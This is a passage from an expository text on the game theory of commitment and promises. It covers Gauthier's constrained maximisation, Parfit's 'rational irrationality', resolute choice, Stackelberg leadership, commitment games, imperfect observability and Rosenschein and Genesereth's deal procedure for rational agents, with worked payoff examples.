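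In the running game, suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *x*. Cooperating then gives Row 3*x* on average, and defecting gives 1 + 4*x*. A straightforward maximiser compares these two numbers and always defects. A constrained maximiser compares 3*x* with 1 and cooperates if *x* is above one third. Constrained maximisers therefore defect against anyone they expect to defect.

If everybody can see what kind of agent everybody else is, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers whenever there are other constrained maximisers to meet. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. They get 3 with each other and 1 with everyone else, for an average of 1 + 2*r*, while straightforward maximisers get 1 from everybody.

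People are not that easy to read. Gauthier's more realistic argument needs only what he calls translucency, which Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes as a reasonably good chance of identifying what type of agent someone is. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited. When neither happens, both players defect and get 1.

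A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*, and then gains 2 over mutual defection with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *r* it meets a straightforward maximiser, and then loses 1 with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is

1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting someone, which is worth 5 instead of 1, so it expects

1 + 4*rq*.

Constrained maximisation is better when 2*rp* > (1 + 3*r*)*q*, or

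*p*/*q* > 3/2 + 1/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| all | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 1/5 | 4 |
| 1/10 | 6.5 |
| 1/100 | 51.5 |

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they expect 1.7 each and the others expect 1.4. If only a tenth are, they expect 0.98, slightly less than the 1 they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting, and the others expect 1.08. Constrained maximisers do better than the others only if they make up more than a fifth of the population. Gauthier's argument therefore gives someone in a mostly trustworthy society a reason to be trustworthy, but not the first few honest people in a dishonest one. If *p* is no more than twice *q*, it gives nobody a reason.

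The formula leaves out one kind of mistake, in which only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, amends the argument to allow for such accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, the amendment should help Gauthier's argument. Each of the two is equally likely to get 5 or 0, for an average of 2.5, whereas the formula counts the encounter as worth 1.

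### Would it be better just to look trustworthy?

Parfit's first reply to Gauthier was that the best thing to be is a straightforward maximiser who looks like a constrained one. Gauthier answered that people are too easy to see through for this to work. In the half-and-half population above, a constrained maximiser expects 1.7. A straightforward maximiser who fools constrained ones with probability *q′* expects 1 + 2*q′*, which is better if *q′* is above 0.35. Anyone who can deceive that well has no reason to become a constrained maximiser, so Parfit's reply matters even if most people are poor liars.

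Hume's "sensible knave" follows the general rule of honesty but takes advantage of the exceptions. Gauthier replied that someone who is really disposed to keep promises can't pick out exceptions to exploit. That is true of trustworthy people, but it doesn't give the knave a reason to become trustworthy.

Even if everyone is transparent, Row and Column may not cooperate if each will do so only when expecting the other to. Mintoff compares them to two people who each wait for the other to make the first move. Redefining constrained maximisers as agents who cooperate with constrained maximisers would be circular, and programs that read each other's code run into a version of this problem. Mintoff reports a neater suggestion from Richmond Campbell: constrained maximisers are ready to return cooperation when they move second, like a farmer who comes back the next day to help with the harvest,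 and they cooperate in simultaneous games with anyone else who is ready to do that.

Gauthier also treats *r* as fixed while an agent chooses a disposition. Mintoff objects that this is inconsistent, because Gauthier has agents reason about each other's choices when they decide whether to cooperate or defect, but has them take each other's dispositions as given when they choose their own. Franssen similarly argues that Gauthier's argument works only for a single rational actor entering a population of people who follow rules without reasoning about them. One possible reply is that Gauthier is asking which disposition it is best to have, and describes agents as choosing one only to illustrate that question. Mintoff thinks this version is inconsistent too, because agents who already have dispositions still live among others whose dispositions respond to theirs.

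### A rational disposition to act irrationally

Suppose all of this could be repaired, and it really is best to be trustworthy. Gauthier infers that keeping the promise is then rational, because it comes from a rational disposition. Parfit rejects this inference, which is their real point of disagreement.

Parfit draws on Schelling for his first counterexample. An armed robber threatens to shoot the narrator's children unless the narrator opens the safe, but will probably kill everyone even if the narrator does. The narrator swallows a drug that causes a short spell of madness and answers torture with "please go on". Threats no longer work, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational. But if the narrator also burns their own manuscripts while mad, because they want to preserve them, it would be odd to call that rational just because it comes from a useful state of mind.

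Gauthier originally held that it is rational to keep such a promise. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes a case that made him change his position. Two transparent people live on a desert island. One regularly makes threats and carries them out. The other can avoid slavery only by becoming someone who ignores all threats. This works well until the first person, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless given a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational to refuse and die, because it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats.

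Gauthier at first accepted this, and later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. This seems to handle the coconut case until Parfit adds that ignoring threats had saved this person's life some years earlier. Acquiring the disposition was then good for them overall, so the revised view again requires them to die for a coconut. A further revision would require the disposition to be worth having at the time of acting. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but for Gauthier it gives the wrong one about promises. Trustworthiness is useful to the hitchhiker in the desert, but at the front door they only lose by it, and would gain by dropping it for five minutes if they could.

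Gauthier also argues that people do better if they believe his theory of rationality than if they believe the standard one. In an early version of this argument, he claimed that the standard theory itself recommends the switch. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendations don't matter. More generally, a belief can be useful but false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, they would have good reason to try to believe it, but it would still be false.

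Parfit therefore keeps the standard claim about rational choice but gives up the idea that a rational person never acts irrationally. Someone in the hitchhiker's position should become trustworthy if they can, and will then act irrationally by paying once they get home. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". According to the abstract of *The Rationality of Promising*, insofar as markets depend on binding promises, they depend on people being somewhat irrational.

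In practice, Gauthier and Parfit give nearly the same advice, which is to become a person who keeps promises. Their disagreement matters mainly for an agent who can still reconsider after being driven home. If such an agent agrees with Parfit and always does what it believes to be rational, it won't pay, and a driver who can predict this will leave it in the desert.

### Sticking to a plan, or choosing a policy

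Edward McClennen proposes an alternative, resolute choice, which he applies to Gauthier in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. A resolute agent works out which plan is best, adopts it, and then treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out. It doesn't need to give itself a disposition that later overrides its judgement. It is usually contrasted with a sophisticated agent, who predicts what it will want at each later point and discards any plan it would abandon. A sophisticated hitchhiker discards the plan "get a lift, then pay" and stays in the desert. A resolute hitchhiker with the same preferences gets home and pays the reward, which satisfies more of those preferences than staying in the desert.

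The obvious objection is that the benefit is already in the past when payment is due. Discussing a threat that has failed to deter, Parfit grants that the earlier policy may have depended on a willingness to carry out the threat, but asks, "why should she remain faithful now?" A defender of resolute choice can answer that the plan hasn't harmed the person who has reached home, since they would still be in the desert if they were the sort of person who asks that question and acts on the answer. Parfit can still reply that this is an excellent reason to have been resolute, but no reason to hand over the money.

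Resolute choice also gives a different answer to the toxin puzzle. A resolute agent intends to drink the toxin, drinks it, and ends up a million dollars richer after a day of illness. Kavka would deny that the agent could form this intention, but he also says that reasons for acting can be features of the act itself as well as its consequences. If having settled on an act can be such a feature, the agent has a reason to drink. Similarly, the Mental States First theory holds that a promise expresses a resolution, which differs from an ordinary intention because dropping it for a better offer is a failing. Someone who says "I promise to come to your show, unless something better turns up" hasn't made a promise.

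Some decision theorists go further and don't require a plan. They say an agent should follow the best policy, meaning the best rule for what to do in each situation. Functional decision theory takes this approach. Suppose getting home is worth 100 to the hitchhiker, the reward costs 10, and the driver correctly predicts what the hitchhiker will do with probability *a*. A policy of paying is worth 90*a*, and a policy of not paying is worth 100(1 − *a*). Paying is the better policy if *a* is above about 0.53, so the driver only has to predict slightly better than chance. Even a hitchhiker who had never thought about paying before reaching home should then pay.

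*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a forum post, suggests that human evolution selected for minds that can recognise such acts as optimal even though they can no longer bring any benefit. The acts would feel like things one ought to do. This may explain why people feel bound, but it does not show that they should act on the feeling.

Evaluating policies means giving up the claim that a rational agent considers only future consequences. The agent at the front door pays the driver for the sake of an outcome that is already settled, because its policy helped to settle it. By the same reasoning, if ignoring every threat was the best policy before the coconut threat arrived, and no weaker policy would have worked, then a policy evaluator should refuse and be blown up. One can accept that, as Gauthier once did, or try to explain why promises and threats differ, which takes more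 than the feeling that paying the driver is sensible and dying over a coconut isn't.

### Can people who only want to do good make promises?

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that promises would fail even without self-interest, among perfectly rational act-utilitarians who all knew that the others were too. Act-utilitarians always do whatever will produce the most good overall, so they don't regard "I promised" as a reason in itself. The promise makes a difference only if the other person is relying on it, since breaking it would then do harm. But the other person will rely on it only if they expect the promiser to have a reason to keep it. Neither the reliance nor the reason can arise first, so the promise has no effect.

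David Lewis replied to Hodgson in "Utilitarianism and Truthfulness" (1972). Lewis discussed truth-telling, to which Hodgson had applied the same argument, but his reply also applies to promises. If people expect promises to be kept, act-utilitarians have good reason to keep them, and the expectation is correct. Rationality and benevolence don't rule this out, and Hodgson showed only that they don't produce the expectation by themselves. People can get it from other sources, such as experience of a convention that has worked before.

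Hodgson found the babbling equilibrium described in the previous section and took it for the only one. Roberto could ignore Susan's message about the restaurant, but he could also believe it, and they would both be right to continue that way. Hodgson's conclusion holds only if these agents know nothing relevant except that they are all rational and benevolent. Lewis has to accept that act-utilitarianism alone doesn't explain why anyone trusts a promise.

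Lewis's reply covers promises that help people coordinate. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, act-utilitarians don't need promises. If Row cares about the total, cooperating gives 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector, so Row cooperates with or without a promise. In the Stag Hunt, the total is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they hunt different animals. A promise is useful there, and keeping it does the most good once the other hunter believes it.

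The hitchhiker is harder to help. If the hitchhiker is a transparent act-utilitarian who thinks the reward would do more good at a charity than with the driver, the charity will get the money. A selfish driver can foresee this and won't offer the ride.

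## What can an agent gain by binding itself without conditions?

The stranded hitchhiker would get home under any theory of rationality if they could give up the power to refuse payment. An agent that can really bind itself doesn't need a trustworthy disposition or the resolve to follow a plan, because it can't act differently even if it later changes its mind.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a player can become stronger by having fewer options. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to pay $16,000. Just saying "I won't go any higher" isn't credible, because the buyer would still gain $3,000 by paying $17,000. But if the buyer first makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, buying at $17,000 would lose them $2,000, so their refusal is credible. A seller who prefers $16,000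 to no sale then has to accept that price.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with two requirements for a binding commitment to work, which are that it is irreversible and that the other side reliably learns of it. For example, a buyer might bet a third party that he won't pay more than a set price. He gains nothing from the bet if he can cancel it or can't prove to the seller that it exists.

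### Leading and following

Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed a case of this in 1934, in which one of two competing firms fixes its output before the other. Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the player who responds the follower. In the game below, the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
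| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top is dominant for the leader, who gets 1 more from it than from bottom whatever the follower does. The follower wants to play left against top and right against bottom. Without commitment, the leader plays top, the follower plays left, and the leader gets 2.

If the leader commits to bottom before the follower chooses, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. Playing a dominated action lowers the leader's payoff by 1, but moving the follower from left to right raises it by 2.

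The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice, for instance by handing the decision to a machine with known odds. Suppose the leader commits to playing top with probability *p*. The follower expects *p* from left and 1 − *p* from right, so plays right if *p* is below 1/2. The leader then expects 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*.

| Leader's commitment | Follower's reply | Leader expects | Follower expects |
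|---|---|---|---|
| none | left | 2 | 1 |
| bottom | right | 3 | 1 |
| top with probability 0.4 | right | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| top with probability 0.49 | right | 3.49 | 0.51 |
| top with probability 0.6 | left | 1.6 | 0.6 |

So the leader can get as close to 3.5 as it likes, which leaves the follower worse off. This works only if the follower knows the odds but can't see which row the machine picked. If it could see the row, it would play left against top and right against bottom, and at even odds the leader would average only 2.5.

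Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to study how hard it is to compute the best commitment in larger games. With two players, the method is simple. For each of the follower's actions, the leader finds the most profitable mixture that makes that action a best reply, and then chooses the best of these mixtures. In the example, left is a best reply only if *p* is at least 1/2, which gives the leader at most 2, and right only if *p* is at most 1/2, which gives up to 3.5.

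*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a leader who can commit to any random mixture of actions does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the game with simultaneous moves, and at least as well as if both players could follow recommendations from a shared random device. Committing to a single action doesn't guarantee this. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player who commits to heads always loses, while one who commits to a fair toss breaks even on average.

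### When both players can rule things out

In these games, the modeller decides who leads. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, instead lets both players commit. In the first stage, each player can rule out some of their own actions, and in the second they play the game with the actions that remain. A player can keep all of their actions, only one, or any number in between. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind the troops rules out retreat but can still choose where to fight.

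In the leader and follower game, one equilibrium has the leader rule out top while the follower rules out nothing, which gives payoffs of 3 and 1. But the original outcome is still an equilibrium. If the follower rules out right in the first stage, the leader would get only 1 by giving up top, and so keeps it. Ishii (2022) explains in *Commitment games revisited* that this is quite general. Two players can always commit to the actions of an existing equilibrium that doesn't involve randomising, and then neither has a reason to do anything else, so the power to commit adds possible outcomes without removing the bad ones.

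In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) work out exactly which outcomes unconditional binding adds in a common type of economic model. Each of two players picks a number, such as a price or a tax rate. For any choice by the other player, each has one best choice, and their payoff falls as they move away from it in either direction. Before picking, each player can restrict themselves to an interval of numbers.

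The main finding is that, in any outcome the players can reach by committing to intervals, at least one of them is choosing a best reply from the original game. If neither were, each would want to move but be stuck at the edge of their own interval. One player could then have gained by committing to a slightly better number instead, because the other would have stayed at the edge. So the original commitments would not have been an equilibrium.

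Only four pairs of commitments therefore need checking for any given outcome. In each pair, one player commits to a single number, and the other rules out either everything above their best reply to that number or everything below that reply. If none of the four pairs produces the outcome, no pair of intervals will.

For example, suppose two firms sell similar products and have no costs. Each sells an amount equal to 1, minus its own price, plus half the other firm's price.

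| | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.444 each |
| Firm 1 commits to its best price | 0.71 and 0.68 | 0.446 and 0.460 |
| Best prices for the two together | 1 and 1 | 0.5 each |

Firm 1 can also commit to any price between 0.67 and 0.71 if Firm 2 rules out prices above its best reply to that price. Firm 1 then has no reason to go higher, because Firm 2 will not follow, or lower, because Firm 2 would cut its price too. Firm 2's commitment works because it rules out only higher prices, so Firm 2 can still respond to a cut.

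Both firms gain slightly from commitment here, and Firm 2 gains more by following than Firm 1 does by leading. Bade and colleagues prove that outcomes reached through intervals are inefficient except by coincidence, provided that payoffs vary smoothly and neither player is at the limit of what the original game allows. One player is choosing a best reply, so a small change in that player's action would barely reduce their own payoff and could noticeably raise the other's. A deal could therefore benefit both, but the players can't reach it if each restricts only their own actions.

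Bade and colleagues apply this to tax treaties. Two countries that compete for mobile capital set their taxes too low. If each writes limits into its own law, both can do better than they would without a treaty, but not as well as they would under an enforceable agreement.

Committing in several rounds makes no difference in their model, but it can in games with a short list of actions. Ishii constructs a game in which each player has five actions, *a* to *e*, and the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. With one round of commitments and no randomising, they can get at most 2 each. With four rounds, they can get 9 and 10. First, player 1 gives up *e*. Player 2 then gives up *d* and *e*, player 1 gives up *c* and *d*, and player 2 gives up everything but *a*. Each commitment removes a temptation that would have made the other player's next commitment unsafe. If the players had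 to make these commitments all at once, player 1 would keep *e* and use it against player 2, who could only play *a*.

Sometimes players need the power to commit but never have to use it. In *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013), players can commit over several rounds, pay a small cost each time they give up actions, and can renounce further commitments. In the Stag Hunt, both players then hunt stag in every equilibrium that doesn't involve random commitments. A hunter who feared that the partner would go after hare could give up hare hunting, which would make stag the partner's best reply. If the hunter doesn't do this, the partner can infer that the hunter already expects them both to hunt stag. The cost rules out the equilibrium in which both commit to hare, because once one hunter has committed to hare, the other will hunt hare anyway and can save the cost of committing.

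### Why this doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the running example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who can still defect will defect, whatever the other has given up. Mutual cooperation is possible only if both give up defection. The first stage, in which they choose whether to do so, is therefore the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with "give up defection" in place of "cooperate". Keeping the option to defect is dominant, so both keep it and then defect. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, also note that unconditional commitments do not lead to mutual cooperation in this game.

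Randomising doesn't help either. If Row commits to cooperate with probability *p*, Column still defects, and Row's expected payoff is 1 − *p*, which is highest when Row never cooperates. The leader in the earlier game gains from commitment because the follower's best reply depends on what the leader does. Column's best reply is always to defect, so Row can't change it by restricting its own actions. To influence Column, Row needs a commitment that depends on what Column does or has committed to.

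Playing more than once makes such a response possible, even if both players know which round is the last. Suppose they play twice, and Row commits to defect in the first round and to cooperate in the second only if Column cooperated in the first. Column gets 0 + 5 by cooperating and then defecting, compared with 1 + 1 by defecting twice. Row also gets 5. Both do better than the 2 each they would get without commitment, but worse than the 6 each they would get by cooperating twice. Renou shows that the power to commit can lead to fully efficient outcomes in Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known last round.

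### What if the follower might not see the commitment?

So far, the follower has always known exactly what the leader did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of misperceiving the leader's choice eliminates the leader's advantage. His example is essentially the leader and follower game above. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives payoffs for his example in which the leader gets 2 more in every cell than in the game above, and the follower gains or loses the same amount by switching between left and right.

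If the follower sees the wrong row with probability ε, the only equilibrium without randomising is for the leader to play top and the follower to play left whatever it sees. The leader then gets 2, even if ε is only one in a million. There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays bottom. The follower would expect bottom, so if it saw top, it would conclude that it had misperceived the leader's choice and still play right. The leader could then play top and get 4 instead of 3.

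Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium, the leader plays bottom with probability 1 − ε. The follower plays right if it sees bottom, and if it sees top, it plays right with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

Because the leader now occasionally plays top, a follower who sees top can't tell whether the leader played it or the follower misread the move. The two possibilities are equally likely, so the follower is willing to randomise, and it does so with odds that make the leader indifferent between the rows. The leader's expected payoff is 3 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.99 if the follower errs 1% of the time and about 2.88 if it errs 10% of the time. The equilibrium exists when ε is at most 1/4.

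In a third equilibrium, the leader rarely plays bottom and gets little more than 2. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the one in which the leader nearly always plays bottom. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, studied games with more leaders and followers. They found that, barring special payoffs, a game with small noise has equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game with perfect observation.

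Huck and Müller tested the two-player case on 120 economics students in Berlin. The leader's payoffs were 1.6 times those in the table above. Each group had 20 leaders, who played five rounds each, with a different follower each time.

| Chance that the follower saw the wrong row | Leaders who chose bottom in round 1 | Leaders who chose bottom in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
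| 10% | 7 | 14 |

With noise, leaders learned to commit, the opposite of what Bagwell's result would suggest. Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders without noise were bored and chose top for a change. However, followers didn't randomise as the equilibrium requires. In the group with 10% noise, they should have played right in 37.5% of the cases where they saw top, but they did so in only 7 of 48 (about 15%). They seem to have mostly believed what they saw, and with good reason, since many leaders did play top.

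A leader's mistakes can make commitment more valuable. Suppose that a leader who means to play bottom slips and plays top with probability τ. If τ is greater than ε, a follower who sees top should conclude that the leader has probably slipped, and play left. The leader then has a good reason to play bottom whenever it can, and neither player has to randomise.

A similar problem arises when the follower can see the leader's action perfectly but has to pay a little to look. A follower who is sure of what the leader will do won't pay, and a leader whom nobody is watching plays top. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, a small cost of looking gives players the same equilibrium payoffs as if the leader's action were invisible. The leader and follower game is an exception if players can randomise. If looking costs *c*, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays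 bottom with probability 1 − *c*, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays right. The leader's expected payoff is still 3. The same paper finds that commitment is valuable again in the standard games if players sometimes make mistakes, because this also gives the follower a reason to look.

### Sending someone else to play

A player can also commit by hiring an agent and paying them to do what the player would not do in person. In the leader and follower game, the leader could offer the agent a small bonus for playing bottom. If the follower can read the contract and the leader can't change it, the follower plays right, and the leader gets 3 minus the bonus.

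Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai (1991) studied games in which both sides hire agents and commit to paying them according to the outcome. Dutta and Ishii point out that this effectively lets players change their own payoffs. Such contracts can make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which giving up actions cannot do. Suppose Row and Column each promise their agent a small bonus if the two agents choose the same action, and each agent can read both contracts. If both agents cooperate, neither wants to switch. If Row instead pays its agent to defect, Column's agent will see this and defect too. Row then gets 1 rather than 3, so it has no reason to change the contract.

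The agents would also earn their bonuses if both defected. To predict only the efficient outcome, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai have to make a further assumption about how rational agents choose among equilibria.

The outcomes change if outsiders can't read the contracts, a case that Michael Katz examined in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991). Row can secretly pay its agent to defect while Column's agent cooperates, which gives Row 5. Column can work this out and do the same, so they are back to mutual defection. Similarly, in the leader and follower game, the leader would secretly pay its agent to play top, and the follower, expecting this, would play left.

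A hidden contract could still bind the leader if the agent had strong preferences of their own. The leader gains only 1 by playing top instead of bottom, so if the follower knows that the agent dislikes playing top enough to demand more than 1 for it, the follower can expect bottom without seeing the contract. Even a published contract may not convince the follower if the leader can make a secret side deal with the agent. The follower then needs to know both what the contract says and that the agent won't take a bribe.

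## How do offers that bind only when matched lead to agreement?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0, so neither player cooperates. A promise to cooperate avoids that risk if it binds only once the other player has made a matching promise. In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (IJCAI 1985), Rosenschein and Genesereth turned this idea into a procedure for computer programs.

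At the time, almost everyone who studied systems of several AI agents assumed that the agents had the same goals, or at least goals that didn't conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption and gave cases where it fails, such as two automated secretaries that have to agree on a meeting time while each represents its own employer. On a Hebrew University web page about his early work, Rosenschein describes their paper as the first AI research to use game theory to analyse interactions among agents.

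### The procedure

All agents simultaneously reveal an offer and a fallback move. An offer is a set of joint moves the agent would accept, where a joint move specifies an action for every agent. The deal consists of the joint moves that appear in every offer, which for two agents is *O*₁ ∩ *O*₂. If the deal contains several joint moves, a fair arbiter picks one and announces it. Every agent must then carry out its part. If no joint move appears in every offer, every agent must make its fallback move.

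Rosenschein and Genesereth also require an agent that accepts some payoff to accept every joint move that gives it as much or more. An offer is therefore defined by the lowest payoff the agent will accept. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, Row can accept only 5, accept 3 or more, accept 1 or more, or accept anything.

The table gives Row's expected payoff for each pair of offers if both players fall back on defection and the arbiter picks at random from the overlap, with equal chances.

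| | Column accepts only 5 | Column accepts 3 or more | Column accepts 1 or more | Column accepts anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts only 5** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Row accepts 3 or more** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Row accepts 1 or more** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Row accepts anything** | 0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.25 |

For instance, if Row and Column both accept any payoff of 3 or more, each player's offer contains mutual cooperation and the outcome in which only that player defects. The offers overlap only in mutual cooperation, so each player gets 3. If both accept only a payoff of 5, the offers don't overlap, and both players defect.

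### What a rational agent offers

Let pay(*m*, *O*) be the set of payoffs an agent might receive if it names fallback *m* and offer *O*. An offer *P* is irrational if, for some *m*, another offer *O* is sure to do better, meaning that every payoff in pay(*m*, *P*) is lower than every payoff in pay(*m*, *O*).

What an agent might receive depends on what the others might offer. In the worst case, they might offer anything, and their offers might depend on its own. The agent can instead assume that their offers are rational, that their offers are fixed whatever it does, or both. Rosenschein and Genesereth call the two assumptions together "individual deal rationality". Three of their theorems matter for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

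Theorem 1 implies that an agent can always rationally offer its own best outcome. If the others match the offer, the agent gets that outcome, and if they don't, it is no worse off than if it had offered nothing.

Theorem 2 concerns outcomes that are no better for an agent than what it is sure to get by making some fallback move without a deal. If the others' offers are fixed, the agent has a rational offer that leaves out such an outcome, unless it is the agent's best outcome. The others' offers need to be fixed because a perverse opponent might accept the agent's favourite deal only if the agent had also offered a terrible one, and then the agent might do better by offering both.

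Theorem 5 shows that, under individual deal rationality, each agent has a rational offer that also leaves out every outcome that is worse for everybody than some other outcome. Anyone who would accept the worse outcome must also accept the better one, so no agent needs to offer the worse one to get a deal.

Corollary 6 applies the theorems to the Prisoner's Dilemma. From Row's side, the argument goes as follows:

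1. Row can offer the outcome in which only Row defects, since that is Row's best (Theorem 1).
2. Row should not offer the outcome in which only Column defects, because it gives Row 0 and defecting without a deal gives at least 1 (Theorem 2).
3. Row can leave out mutual defection, because both prefer mutual cooperation (Theorem 5).
4. Column reasons as Row did in step 2, and so will not offer to cooperate while Row defects. Row's offer from step 1 will therefore go unmatched.
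5. Row then loses nothing by adding mutual cooperation to its offer.
6. Column reasons in the same way. Both offers now contain mutual cooperation and nothing else in common, so the players make that deal and get 3 each.

Theorem 2 would also have been enough for step 3, because mutual defection gives Row no more than the 1 it can get without a deal.

### Does the argument work?

Steps 2 and 4 claim that every offer containing the bad outcome is irrational, which is slightly stronger than Theorem 2. The theorem proves only that Row has a rational offer without that outcome. The table shows that the stronger claim holds in the running example, because offering to accept anything gives Row less than offering to accept 3 or more, whatever Column offers. The same is true for Column, so Row can ignore the last column of the table.

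Step 5 is a bigger problem because, in the three columns that remain, accepting 3 or more only weakly dominates accepting only 5. It is never worse for Row, but it is better only if Column is also willing to cooperate. If Column accepts only 5, Row gets 1 either way. If both players accept only 5, neither can gain by changing only their own offer, so mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium outcome. The corollary states that the agents will cooperate, but its proof shows only that the offers that lead to cooperation are rational, not that they are the only rational ones.

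This bad equilibrium resembles the babbling equilibrium of cheap talk, but it doesn't seem very threatening. Unlike a doubtful hunter in the Stag Hunt, a doubtful Row risks nothing by accepting a payoff of 3 or more. Even if Column might foolishly offer to accept anything, holding out is better for Row only if Row thinks that offer is more than twice as likely as one that accepts mutual cooperation but refuses exploitation.

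The fallback moves matter too, even though nobody makes them when a deal succeeds, because each player's readiness to defect without a deal gives the other a reason to agree. If Column's fallback were to cooperate, Row could refuse every deal, defect, and get 5. Row prefers the deal only if Column would cooperate at most half the time without one.

If nobody compels the players to keep the deal, the arbiter's announcement does not bind them, and both will still defect. Rosenschein and Genesereth's claim that "with the presence of communication, in fact, there is no dilemma" therefore holds only if something compels the players. The compulsion does not have to be absolute, as a large enough penalty for breaking the deal would also work.

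Compulsion isn't enough by itself either, because it helps only when the matching rule binds both players. The procedure therefore solves the dilemma by assuming something close to Nash's umpire. The theorems show which agreement the players would bring to the umpire.

### When several deals are possible

The theorems often leave an agent with several rational offers. Rosenschein and Genesereth give this example:

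| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **First player chooses B** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

The first player could accept only 5, accept 3 or more, or accept 2 or more. The paper assumes "similar bargainers", so each player expects the other to use the same cut-off. If both accept only 5, they reach no deal. If both accept 3 or more, they agree on 3 each. If both accept 2 or more, the arbiter might pick either 3 each or 2 each. So 3 or more is the best cut-off. The paper doesn't specify what the players would get without a deal, but 3 each is also better than the 2.5 each would expect in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where both choose at random.

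The same assumption would remove the bad equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row and Column always use the same cut-off, only the diagonal of the earlier table matters, and its highest payoff is 3. However, Row now reasons as if Column's offer will change whenever Row's does, whereas Theorems 2 and 5 treat the other offers as fixed. The assumption also requires the two players' payoffs to be on a common scale, which, as the authors acknowledge, utility theory doesn't ordinarily allow. Dividing one player's payoffs by ten wouldn't change that player's preferences, but a cut-off of 3 would then rule out every deal.

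In Chicken, similar bargainers who accept any outcome that gives them at least 3 will both yield and get 3. If they accept 2 or more, the outcomes acceptable to both also include the two in which only one driver yields, so each might get 2, 3 or 5. Neither set of payoffs dominates the other, so the basic model doesn't determine which offer is better. If the arbiter is equally likely to pick each acceptable outcome, the wider offer is better, because its payoff averages 10/3 rather than 3.

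However, a driver who expects the other to accept 2 or more can do even better by accepting only 5, because the only overlap is then the outcome in which the other driver yields. If both drivers do this, they reach no deal. This problem is closer to Chicken itself than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which Rosenschein and Genesereth compare it. If one driver accepts only 5 and will otherwise hold firm, the other does better by accepting 2 than by also holding out and getting 0.

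A conjunctive offer is a package of joint moves that binds only if the other side offers exactly the same package. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, a couple disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. Both can offer the package "opera and fight", and an arbiter then picks one of the two. Each expects a payoff of 1.5 (the average of 2 at their favourite event and 1 at the other's), compared with 2/3 if they both randomise without a deal. If either drops the event they like less, the packages no longer match and neither offer binds.

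Packages also help in Chicken. If both drivers offer the package of the two outcomes in which exactly one driver yields, each expects 3.5, more than the 3.33 from ordinary offers. But packages don't prevent hard bargaining. One person could still insist on the opera, and the other might give in, so Rosenschein and Genesereth need the similar bargainers assumption to get a unique solution.

If the agents know they will play a fixed number of games, they can treat these as one large game and make offers that cover all of them. The couple could agree on the opera this week and the fight next week, which gives each a payoff of exactly 3 over the two weeks without tossing a coin.

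Offers that cover only some of the agents are harder to handle. An agent might promise incompatible actions to two different partners, so the rules for making offers have to prevent this. The paper leaves open whether an agent excluded from a deal must make its original fallback move or can change it after learning what the others have agreed.

### What agents can do without communicating

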